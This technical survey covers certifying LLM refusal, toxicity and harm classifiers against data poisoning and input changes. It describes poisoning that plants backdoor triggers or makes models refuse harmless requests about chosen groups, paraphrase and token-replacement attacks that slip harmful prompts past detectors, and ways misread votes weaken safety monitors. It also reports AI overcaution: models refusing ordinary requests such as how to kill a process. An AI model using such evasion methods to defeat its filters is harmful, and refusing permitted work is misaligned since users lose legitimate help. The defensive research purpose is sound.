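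Both measures also have simpler faults. Stability is too strict because a change from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately" counts as a successful attack even though the model still refuses. Validity is too lenient because it rules out only one harmful opening. If the reference answer begins with "Sure", the certificate does not cover an answer that begins with "Here" or "First". Some openings are also ambiguous, because "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" start with the same token.

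Certifying more tokens is of limited help in certifying a refusal. For a single change to the data, the plain vote certified the first six tokens of an answer on average, and the run-off about eight. A typical tokeniser splits "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" so that the sixth token is "can" and the seventh is "'t", so a six-token certificate would not cover the token that makes the sentence a refusal. At k = 9, the run-off certified about one token on average, and the plain vote certified less.

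### Stock refusals

Ghitu and Wicker found that agreement rises again later in the answer. They had OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B vote on phrases of five tokens. The first two phrases had radii similar to those from the token-by-token vote, but the next three were much more robust. In the answers they read, well-aligned models tended to fall back on a standard refusal, so their wording converged.

A certificate for the whole answer is limited by the answer's weakest phrase, usually an early one, so the radii of later phrases do not strengthen it. But those radii suggest that the models agreed about refusing more often than their opening words showed. A vote on refusal itself could use that agreement from the start.

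Ghitu and Wicker think the effect grows with the number of shards because each model then has less data to learn from. Some of the agreement may therefore come from models that have seen too few examples and fall back on a stock refusal without having learned which requests are dangerous. Their votes would raise the radius on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Detecting refusal

The defender has to define refusal before taking a vote on it. A workable definition is that an answer is a refusal if it withholds what the prompt asked for. The predicate classifier then needs both the prompt and the whole answer as input, because an answer can open with an apology and still provide what was asked for.

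The definition also has to cover answers that fit no standard pattern. When asked whether to run over someone blocking a car, the models that Rando and Tramèr trained without poison replied "Sorry, what?", and some of the lightly poisoned ones replied "Please don't do this." Neither answer helps the user, but a search for "I can't" would miss both.

Partial refusals are the hardest to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two people who labelled the same 500 responses agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals. A yes/no predicate has no middle category, so the defender must decide beforehand whether to count partial refusals as refusals or as compliance. Counting them as compliance is safer if the aim is to keep harmful content from users.

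*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals automatically: searching for common phrases, training a small classifier on labelled examples, or using a general-purpose language model as a judge. Searching takes little compute but depends on the list of phrases, and a classifier trained on generic data may miss the way a particular application refuses.

Two studies checked such detectors against human labels. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used answers to requests with biosecurity risks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used XSTest, a set of prompts for identifying models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

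| Detector | Accuracy in Quan and colleagues | Accuracy in Joad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Trained classifier | 90.0% (SORRY-Bench judge) | 96.3% (WildGuard) |
| General model as judge | 94.0% (GPT-4o) | – |

Phrase matching came last on both test sets, and on the biosecurity set it found only 56.4% of the refusals. Its accuracy differed by more than twelve points between the two sets, so a defender should measure a detector's accuracy on answers from their own base models.

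Accuracy can also overstate how good a refusal detector is when most responses are refusals. The detector in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time, but 86% of the responses were refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have scored almost as well.

For a refusal certificate, the more dangerous mistake is to label a helpful answer to a harmful request as a refusal, because this adds a false vote for refusal. Language-model judges seem prone to this mistake. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the joint verdict of two judges with a human's on 89 answers, many chosen for their difficulty. The judges' verdict matched the human's on 81. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges' verdict was refusal and the human's was compliance. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a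 study of how safety training affects answers about culture, people checked 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer.

### Pooling differently worded refusals

Suppose twenty base models answer a harmful request. Eight begin with "I'm sorry", seven with "I can't" and three with "As", as in "As an AI, I won't help with this". All eighteen refuse. The other two begin with "Sure" and comply. The certified radius depends on what the defender counts:

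| What the defender counts | Votes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 8, 7, 3, 2 | 0 |
| Votes needed for "Sure" to win | 2, against 8, 7 and 3 | 3 |
| First token, with "I'm" split after the "I" | 15, 3, 2 | 5 |
| Whether the answer refuses | 18, 2 | 7 |

The vote on opening words certifies nothing, because one changed model could put "I can't" ahead of "I'm sorry", even though both are refusals. The targeted certificate for "Sure" is unaffected by this harmless switch and covers three changes to the data, but an attacker could still promote another compliant opening. Voting on the first token raises the radius to 5 because it counts "I'm sorry" and "I can't" together, but it would also count "I can help" with them.

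The refusal vote has a margin of 16, so by Levine and Feizi's theorem its result stays the same under up to seven changes to the training data. Ghitu and Wicker did not run such a vote.

The spread of wordings in this example is realistic. Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most common refusal sentence made up only 38.4% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. If twenty models produced wordings in the same proportions, about eight would give that sentence.

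Pooling can also reverse the result. If eight of twenty models begin with "I can't", six with "Sure" and six with "Here", then "I can't" wins the vote on opening words and the ensemble looks safe, although twelve models comply. The vote on refusal instead favors compliance by 12 to 8, with a radius of 1.

The larger radius also depends on how the classifier labels each answer. If the three answers that begin with "As" gave the requested instructions after a disclaimer, the true count would be 15 to 5 and the radius 4. A classifier based only on the disclaimers would still give a count of 18 to 2.

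### Poisoning that makes models refuse

Some attackers want models to refuse more often. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added examples to fine-tuning data that taught models to refuse harmless requests about chosen groups, such as men, lawyers or supporters of a political party. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of requests on the targeted topics. With 12% poisoned, the models they tested refused almost 90% of such requests but only about 2% of harmless requests on other subjects, so ordinary testing could easily miss the change.

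Poisoning can make a model discriminate. When Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of a medical chatbot's training data, it refused questions from patients of one ethnic group, and the rate at which patients got an answer differed by 23 percentage points between groups. Filters for harmful text would not catch this, because a polite refusal contains no harmful text.

The refusal vote covers this attack too, because the two-label certificate is symmetrical. If eighteen of twenty models answer a harmless medical question and two refuse, the verdict "complies" has a radius of 7. But the published attack is far larger, at 2% of 10,000 training examples. That is 200 examples, or about ten in each of twenty shards. The attackers also added ordinary answers about comparable groups to make the refusals more selective, and a certificate would count those insertions too.

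When attackers may push in either direction, counting a tie as a refusal protects wanted refusals slightly better but makes unwanted ones slightly easier to cause. The defender cannot choose the tie rule prompt by prompt without first deciding which prompts are harmful, and an attacker might be able to influence that decision.

A large radius for "refuses" is therefore desirable only if the model should refuse the prompt. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on their computer, and all twenty models refuse because of the word "kill". The refusal is a mistake even though it has a radius of 9.

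Training models to refuse harmful prompts more readily can also make them refuse harmless ones more often. Joad and colleagues increased refusal in three models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations during generation. They tried vectors derived from eleven kinds of refusal. In each case, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, although the wording of the refusals differed. Preference training is a different intervention, but a defender who uses it to get more unanimous refusals should check for the same side effect.

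The defender can measure certified accuracy separately on harmful test prompts, where the correct verdict is refusal, and harmless ones, where it is compliance. Twenty models that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful set at k = 9 and 0% on the harmless set. Their first-token stability, Ghitu and Wicker's measure, would be high if they all began with the same word, because it does not depend on whether the prompt called for a refusal.

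## Certifying toxicity from a score and a threshold

A refusal detector usually returns yes or no, but most toxicity classifiers return a number. The defender has to choose a threshold at which an answer counts as toxic before there is a predicate to vote on.

### What a toxicity score measures

For most of the past decade, researchers got their toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They note that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it can miss abuse that appears later in an answer.

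*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) helped make Perspective a standard tool for testing language models. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from the web, gave models the first half of each and had Perspective score what the models wrote next. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. For 48% of the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Three of the researchers also judged 100 GPT-2 texts and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them.

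Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection of text. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. If only 5% of the texts in a real collection are toxic, then by Bayes' rule a text with the same score has about an 11% chance of being toxic.

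The score therefore has no natural cutoff. Some studies use 0.7 instead of 0.5. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) found in *Something Just Like TRuST* that a threshold of 0.20 worked best on their data. Even at that threshold, the API classified only 50% of their test texts correctly, while calling every text non-toxic would have been right for 53%. RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task, reached 79%. The same threshold may not suit two languages either. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, although the same insult in English scored 0.97.

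### When the scorer changes or closes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023 and found 11,676 above 0.5, down from 21,744. It also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks the least toxic models first, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

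A defender could not have undone the retraining by moving the threshold. About 10,000 openings dropped below 0.5, but 232 rose above it. If the retraining had only rescaled the scores, the texts would have stayed in the same order and could not have crossed the threshold in both directions.

The certificate assumes that the same fixed rule is applied to every answer. If the provider retrains the scorer while the defender is still collecting votes, two base models could write the same answer and get different verdicts. A radius calculated with one version of the scorer also doesn't apply to verdicts from a later version.

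According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the API's scores for 5.9 million existing text snippets, but a defender needs scores for new answers.

Some of the alternatives are easier to hold fixed than others. A defender can download and keep Detoxify, an open classifier, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI may change the model that users call as "omni-moderation-latest". Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open guard models, which are language models trained to check text for safety. They read a written policy along with the text, so the policy is part of the predicate classifier. Editing one sentence of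 the policy can change votes, as retraining can.

### How far people agree

People disagree about which texts are toxic, so even a fixed scorer has no agreed standard to match. Atil and colleagues gave six students three rounds of training before having them label texts as toxic or not. The students' agreement was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three earlier datasets had values from 0.46 to 0.64. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), agreement on hate speech was 0.74 for French tweets but 0.54 for English ones, and at least one rater answered yes and another no on 29% of the English tweets.

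People often disagree about how severe a text is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose raters label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". On those posts, the raters would agree if the predicate covered both labels, but not if it covered only hate speech.

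Some apparent disagreements between annotators come from errors or from different but compatible readings. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators initially gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed the comments they had labelled differently, corrected errors and accepted compatible readings, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

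A score in the middle of the scale does not show whether raters disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a comment that condemns men for calling their girlfriends abusive names. Three raters marked it as not offensive, two marked it as offensive, and none chose a rating in between. They also trained models to predict from a text how much its ratings would vary. For toxicity, the predictions correlated with the actual spread at only about 0.3, and the models often underestimated how sharply raters split.

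### One certificate for every threshold

A certificate doesn't determine the right threshold, but a single calculation can cover every possible threshold. Suppose 21 base models answer a prompt, a fixed scorer rates each answer, and the verdict is "non-toxic" if at least 11 scores are below the threshold. At least 11 scores are below the threshold exactly when the 11th lowest is. The 11th lowest of 21 scores is the median, so the majority verdict is "non-toxic" exactly when the median score is below the threshold.

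An attacker who makes four changes to the training data can corrupt at most four base models, whose answers may then get any score. To raise the median as far as possible, the attacker turns the four lowest scores into very high ones, which makes the original 15th score the new 11th. To lower it as far as possible, the attacker turns the four highest scores into very low ones, which makes the original 7th score the new 11th. The median therefore stays between the 7th and 15th of the original scores. If the attacker makes k changes, where k is at most ten, the median stays between the original scores in positions 11 − k and 11 + k.

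Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, proved the general result for models that predict numbers. If n of T models (with T odd) give a value at or below some limit, the median stays at or below it as long as the attacker corrupts no more than n − (T + 1)/2 models. With 21 models this is n − 11, the same radius that the two-label certificate gives for n votes. They did not score generated text or publish the toxicity version, which is an application of their proof.

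Take these invented scores for the 21 answers to one prompt:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.91

The median is 0.24, and four corrupted models can move it no lower than 0.12 and no higher than 0.42. The verdict is therefore certified against four changes if the threshold is above 0.42 ("non-toxic") or at most 0.12 ("toxic"). For thresholds in between, four changes could be enough to reverse it.

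| Threshold | Scores below it | Verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | Toxic | 5 |
| 0.20 | 9 | Toxic | 1 |
| 0.25 | 11 | Non-toxic | 0 |
| 0.40 | 14 | Non-toxic | 3 |
| 0.50 | 16 | Non-toxic | 5 |
| 0.70 | 18 | Non-toxic | 7 |

The defender can compute all these rows from the same 21 scores, so a company that wants a stricter threshold for a children's product doesn't have to run the models again.

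When the threshold is close to the median score, the certificate disappears even if the models agree. Suppose the scores for another prompt all lie between 0.46 and 0.54, with 11 of them below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5 the verdict has a radius of 0, although the score itself is so stable that even ten corrupted models could not move the median out of that range.

One way to handle such cases is to call a prompt's answers non-toxic only if the 15th score, not just the 11th, is below the threshold. Then, if the attacker made at most four changes, the clean median must also have been below the threshold. However, this rule lets an attacker get harmless answers blocked by corrupting fewer models.

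A defender could also average the scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, but toxicity scores cannot go above 1, which limits how far the mean can rise. The median is still much safer when the models agree. If all 21 scores are 0.05, corrupting four models leaves the median at 0.05 but can raise the mean to 0.23.

### TextGuard and poisoned toxicity classifiers

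All of this assumes the scorer is fixed and trustworthy. But a toxicity classifier is also a trained model, and someone who poisons its training data can plant a trigger in it. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) certifies text classifiers against such triggers. Its test datasets include HSOL, a hate-speech dataset with 5,823 short training texts labelled normal or toxic.

Splitting the data by example works badly here because backdoor attacks on classifiers often poison a sizeable share of the texts. Poisoning just 1% of HSOL affects 58 texts, so partition voting would need more than 116 shards of about 50 texts each. Pei and colleagues split the words instead:

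1. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups, and the same word always goes to the same group.
2. The defender cuts each training text into m pieces, one per group, and gives every piece the label of the whole text. Within a piece, the words go into a fixed order.
3. The defender trains one classifier on the pieces from each group.
4. A new text goes through the same split, each classifier labels its own piece, and the majority wins.

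If the trigger is the meaningless word "cf", it can affect only one classifier, even if the attacker has put it in thousands of training texts. A trigger made of several words can affect at most one classifier per word. The two-label certificate then applies to the number of trigger words instead of the number of changed examples, so the result of a unanimous vote among seven classifiers holds against a trigger of up to three words. Rearranging the sentence doesn't help the attacker, because the order of words within each piece is fixed.

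With 10% of HSOL poisoned and a one-word trigger, TextGuard's certified accuracy was 60%, using three groups. Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing. Pei and colleagues also report results for seven groups:

| What the attacker does | No trigger | 1 trigger word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the trigger only to texts already labelled toxic | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
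| Also relabels texts as toxic, 10% poisoned | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| The same, 20% poisoned | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| The same, 30% poisoned | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

At 10% poisoning, a classifier without the defence correctly classified about 97% of these texts, but fewer than 0.1% once they contained a one-word trigger.

These figures are for normal texts that the attacker wants the classifier to call toxic. The opposite attack, which makes the classifier call toxic text normal, is usually worse for a safety filter. The theorem covers both directions, but Pei and colleagues give certified results for only the first.

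The certificate also doesn't cover the damage from false labels. Every piece gets the label of its text, so one relabelled text affects all seven classifiers. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the poisoned ensemble with one trained on the same false labels but without the trigger. The first column of results shows that relabelling alone can halve the accuracy.

Cutting up the texts also leaves each classifier with little context. HSOL texts average about 14 words, so each of seven classifiers sees about two. A classifier can recognise a slur from two words, but it can't tell whether the writer is using it or objecting to it.

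Pei and colleagues also tried an attack that paraphrases texts into a fixed grammatical pattern, which can change more words than the certificate allows for. It succeeded on 44% of HSOL texts against a more accurate version of TextGuard that shows every classifier the whole test text and so loses the guarantee. When the classifiers saw only their own pieces of the text, as the certificate requires, the attack succeeded on 87%.

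### Certifying a verdict against small changes to the text

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, October 2026) certifies a toxicity classifier against changes to the text it judges. The certificate takes the trained classifier as given, so it does not cover poisoned training data.

The classifier is a small state space model, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Each word enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. With u for the current word's embedding, x for the hidden state and s for the score, the model calculates

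x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t  and  s_t = C x_t + D u_t,

where A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. The text counts as toxic if the final score is above zero.

Suppose an attacker can shift every number in every embedding by at most δ. Because the model is linear, the defender can calculate the exact range of final scores that such shifts could produce. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the verdict is certified.

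The width of the range depends mainly on A. Each new word adds at most δ‖B‖ of uncertainty to the hidden state, and A multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most ‖A‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. If ‖A‖ is below 1, a condition called contraction, the total never exceeds δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖), however long the text is. Thapliyal enforces this with a penalty during training. In the experiment, ‖A‖ was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. After 64 words, the longest text the model accepts, the bound on the uncertainty is about 62 times δ‖B‖ with the penalty and almost 2,900 times δ‖B‖ without it.

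Contraction is enough to bound the uncertainty but isn't necessary, so Thapliyal goes too far in calling it the exact line between classifiers that can be certified and those that cannot. For example, if the rows of A are (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), then ‖A‖ is 1.5, but the uncertainty stays bounded because A shrinks it over several steps.

Thapliyal trained the classifier on 10,000 online comments and tested the certificate on 600 others. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments whose verdict was certified:

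| δ | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty clearly helps at the larger values of δ, but the evidence is limited. For toxic comments alone, the certified shares with the penalty are 58.8%, 44.1%, 23.5%, 11.8% and 5.9% at five values of δ. These match 20, 15, 8, 4 and 2 comments out of 34, so the test may have included as few as 34 toxic comments. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs at the smallest δ. If that means 24 percentage points, it is larger than the 18-point gap in the first row.

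The certified changes are also tiny. Thapliyal compared δ with the distances between embeddings of real words and found that a δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. A δ of 0.001 barely reaches the closest synonyms. At the smallest radius, the certificate may therefore cover no real text except the original.

The proof does not cover the paper's larger model, which detects harmful prompts. An attacker who could see only that model's scores got 28 of 30 direct harmful requests past it by replacing up to ten tokens in each.

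A paraphrase can replace every word. "You are stupid" and "I've met smarter furniture" are the same insult with no words in common, and their embeddings may be far apart. Under TextGuard, each replaced word can affect two groups, the old word's and the new one's, so two replacements can affect four of seven classifiers, which is enough to break the guarantee even when the vote is unanimous. A certificate against every rewording would have to cover all texts with the same meaning, and neither a count of trigger words nor a distance between embeddings defines that set.

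## Judging images and text as harmful or harmless: how classifier error enters a certificate

The certificates for refusal and toxicity take the predicate classifier's verdicts at face value, so a harmful answer misread as harmless increases the radius.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, try to account for such mistakes. For models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer, their certificate covers changes to the input image, not to the training data. But like partition voting, it depends on a count of harmless and harmful verdicts, so part of the reasoning carries over.

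### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier against small changes to its input. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the noisy copies still look much like those of the original, so the share of each verdict cannot change much.

Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning verdict. No change to the image smaller than

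R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can then overturn the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The defender cannot run the model on every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. If all 10,000 copies in a sample are judged harmless, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.60. If the sample has only 100 copies, all judged harmless, the limit falls to 0.933 and R to 0.75. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, unlike the partition-voting certificate.

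Smoothing needs a short list of possible verdicts, so Seferis and colleagues use an oracle to label each answer harmful or harmless. They also describe versions that take a vote over a robot's commands or group free-text answers by meaning.

### The LLaVA experiment

Seferis and colleagues used 40 harmful prompts from an earlier study, in which researchers altered an image until a model complied with requests it had refused. One prompt is a request for step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank with a gun. Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, and used Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, as the oracle. For each prompt, they ran LLaVA on up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.5.

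On one of the four prompts plotted individually, LLaVA wrote mostly harmful answers to the noisy images, so there was no harmless verdict to certify. Across all the prompts, 100 noisy copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 gave, close to the ratio for unanimous verdicts (0.75 to 1.60). On four GPUs, certifying took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

The certified changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.60 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

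Gemma received LLaVA's answer without the prompt, so it could not detect an answer that is harmful only in context, such as "Yes, that would work." Seferis and colleagues expect an oracle to be nearly perfect but do not report how often Gemma was wrong. They rely on a theorem that seems to make Gemma's error rate unimportant.

### Equal errors in both directions

Let p be the true share of harmless answers, q the share that the classifier labels harmless, and e the probability that it misreads an answer of either kind. The answers labelled harmless are the harmless ones it reads correctly plus the harmful ones it misreads:

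q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Solving for p gives the correction that Seferis and colleagues use:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the classifier labels 74% of answers "harmless" and e is 0.2, then 90% really are harmless. When it mislabels both groups at the same rate, the larger group loses more answers than it gains, so its measured share falls below its true share, towards one half.

Seferis and colleagues conclude from this that q is a lower bound on p whenever q is above one half and e is below one half. The defender could then calculate the radius from q without knowing e.

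### Unequal errors

Real classifiers rarely make both mistakes equally often. Let a be the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that the classifier flags, and b the false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that it passes. Then

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b,

and, provided a + b is below 1,

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

Subtracting q from both sides shows that q is a lower bound on p only if

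q ≥ b / (a + b).

If a classifier passes half of all harmful answers (b = 0.50) and flags a tenth of harmless ones (a = 0.10), the majority verdict can be "harmless" even when three-quarters of the answers are harmful. In that case, the classifier labels 60% of the answers harmless, but the true share is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 25%.

This classifier gets 10% of the harmless quarter of answers wrong and 50% of the harmful three-quarters, so its overall error rate is 40%, still below one half. Entering e = 0.40 in the equal-error formula would give p = 100%.

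The table shows the effect on the radius for the same classifier, with σ = 0.5 and no allowance for sampling error:

| Labelled harmless (q) | Radius calculated from q | Truly harmless (p) | Radius calculated from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 25% | none |
| 70% | 0.26 | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 83.3% | 0.48 | 83.3% | 0.48 |
| 85% | 0.52 | 87.5% | 0.58 |

Up to 70%, there is no harmless majority to certify. Between 70% and 83.3%, there is a harmless majority, but the simple calculation gives too large a radius. Above 83.3%, the simple calculation is safe.

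The shortcut is safe for a harmless majority of any size if b is no larger than a, because b / (a + b) is then at most one half. For a harmful majority, a must be no larger than b. The shortcut is therefore safe for both verdicts only if a and b are equal.

A classifier can also err by flagging too many answers. Suppose it passes 10% of harmful answers and flags 35% of harmless ones. If it labels 60% of a model's answers harmless, about 91% of all the answers are harmless, compared with 25% for the classifier in the table. The shortcut is then safe but very conservative. Even if every answer were harmless, this classifier would label only 65% of them harmless, giving a radius of 0.19.

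Rogan and Gladen published the correction for unequal error rates in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In the paper's main example, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so the raw score overstates a model's accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

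### Measuring the error rates

The correction requires a and b, which the defender can estimate by having people label a sample of answers. The safe choice is the highest plausible b and the lowest plausible a, because both lower the estimate of p. With q = 0.80, a = 0.10 and b = 0.50, p is 75%. If b could be as high as 0.60, the defender can rely on only 67%. A defender who knows b is 0.50 but nothing about a can set a to zero, which gives 60%.

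In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a judge that makes errors to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labelled answers, then apply the judge to a much larger set. They make the pass mark stricter to account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

Suppose the limit is 25% harmful answers and the judge has the error rates from the table. The judge would then flag 20% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. If the error rates were estimated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers labelled by humans, and the judge then classifies 10,000 more answers, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the pass mark to about 14% at the usual 5% significance level. Almost all of the reduction comes from having only 100 human labels, so running the judge on more answers would hardly help.

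Error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. The correction divides by this number, so when it is close to 0, a small mistake in the error rates can cause a large mistake in p. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence.

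For smoothing, the relevant a and b are the error rates on answers to the particular prompt and image. Running 10,000 noisy copies reduces the sampling error in q, but it doesn't help if the classifier mislabels answers to this prompt more often than usual.

### Very low thresholds

Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2025) smooth text by replacing random tokens with others from the vocabulary. They certified a GPT-4o detector of harmful prompts against an average of 2.02 token changes. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, 2026) combine the two kinds of noise to certify a safety filter that reads an image and its text together. They tested it on memes whose picture and text each pass the filter alone but fail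 it together. When the attacker could also append one token to the text, the average certified image radius was 3.76.

Both papers certify the filter's verdict, which may still be wrong. Delattre and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in using a very low threshold instead of a majority. An input counts as unsafe if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies. This makes an unsafe verdict hard to overturn, but it also makes false positives matter much more. If the filter wrongly flags 0.01% of the noisy copies of a safe input, the smoothed verdict is "unsafe". At the paper's confidence level, four flagged copies out of 10,000 are enough to certify that verdict.

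Readers cannot detect this problem from the radii alone. Chen and colleagues measured theirs on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where a detector that flagged every input would get the largest radii.

### Misread votes in partition voting

Partition voting uses a fixed number of models, so the defender can subtract misread votes instead of correcting a share. The calculation below follows from the two-label certificate but is not a published result.

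Suppose a classifier labels the answers of 500 base models, 480 as harmless and 20 as harmful, which gives a radius of 229. This radius is correct for the classifier's majority verdict, whatever mistakes the classifier makes. A defender who wants to guarantee that most of the answers are truly harmless also has to consider how many of the 480 "harmless" labels are wrong.

An attacker could poison a model so that it writes harmful text the classifier labels harmless. The resulting wrong votes don't weaken the certificate further, because it is already computed as if the attacker controls the vote of every shard they may have reached, whether or not the classifier labels that shard's answer correctly.

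Misread answers from unpoisoned models are different, because the certificate counts those votes as sound. Let m be the number of harmful answers from unpoisoned models that the classifier reads as harmless. After removing these and the k votes the attacker may control, at least v − m − k truly harmless answers remain. They are a majority if

2(v − m) − S ≥ 2k + 1.

Each misread vote therefore lowers the radius by one:

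| Misread votes (m) | Radius for a truly harmless majority (k) | Harmless answers left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 251 |
| 10 | 219 | 251 |
| 100 | 129 | 251 |
| 229 | 0 | 251 |
| 230 | none | 250 |

With ten misread votes and up to 219 changes to the training data, at least 251 of the 500 answers are truly harmless. At least 251 would also be truly harmless if all the models had been trained on clean data, because the models whose training data wasn't poisoned would be unchanged.

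Some of the 20 votes for "harmful" may also come from harmless answers that the classifier misread. Correcting each of these errors would raise the radius by one, but the defender cannot count on them without checking.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

The defender does not know m and cannot work it out from the classifier's average accuracy. Suppose a classifier passes 2% of harmful answers as harmless on a large test set. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 10 of 500 harmful answers to one prompt, and almost never more than 25. The defender could then subtract 25 from every radius and be reasonably safe.

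But the same 2% could come from a classifier that misses every harmful answer to one prompt in fifty and catches every harmful answer to the rest. If all 500 models wrote harmful answers to a prompt it misses, the vote would still be 500 to 0 for "harmless", with a radius of 249.

The classifier's average error limits the share of prompts on which it can misread many answers. If it misreads ten answers per prompt on average, it can misread 230 or more on at most 10/230 of the prompts, or about 4%. This limit is useful for prompts drawn at random, but a user looking for harmful answers can search for prompts in that 4%.

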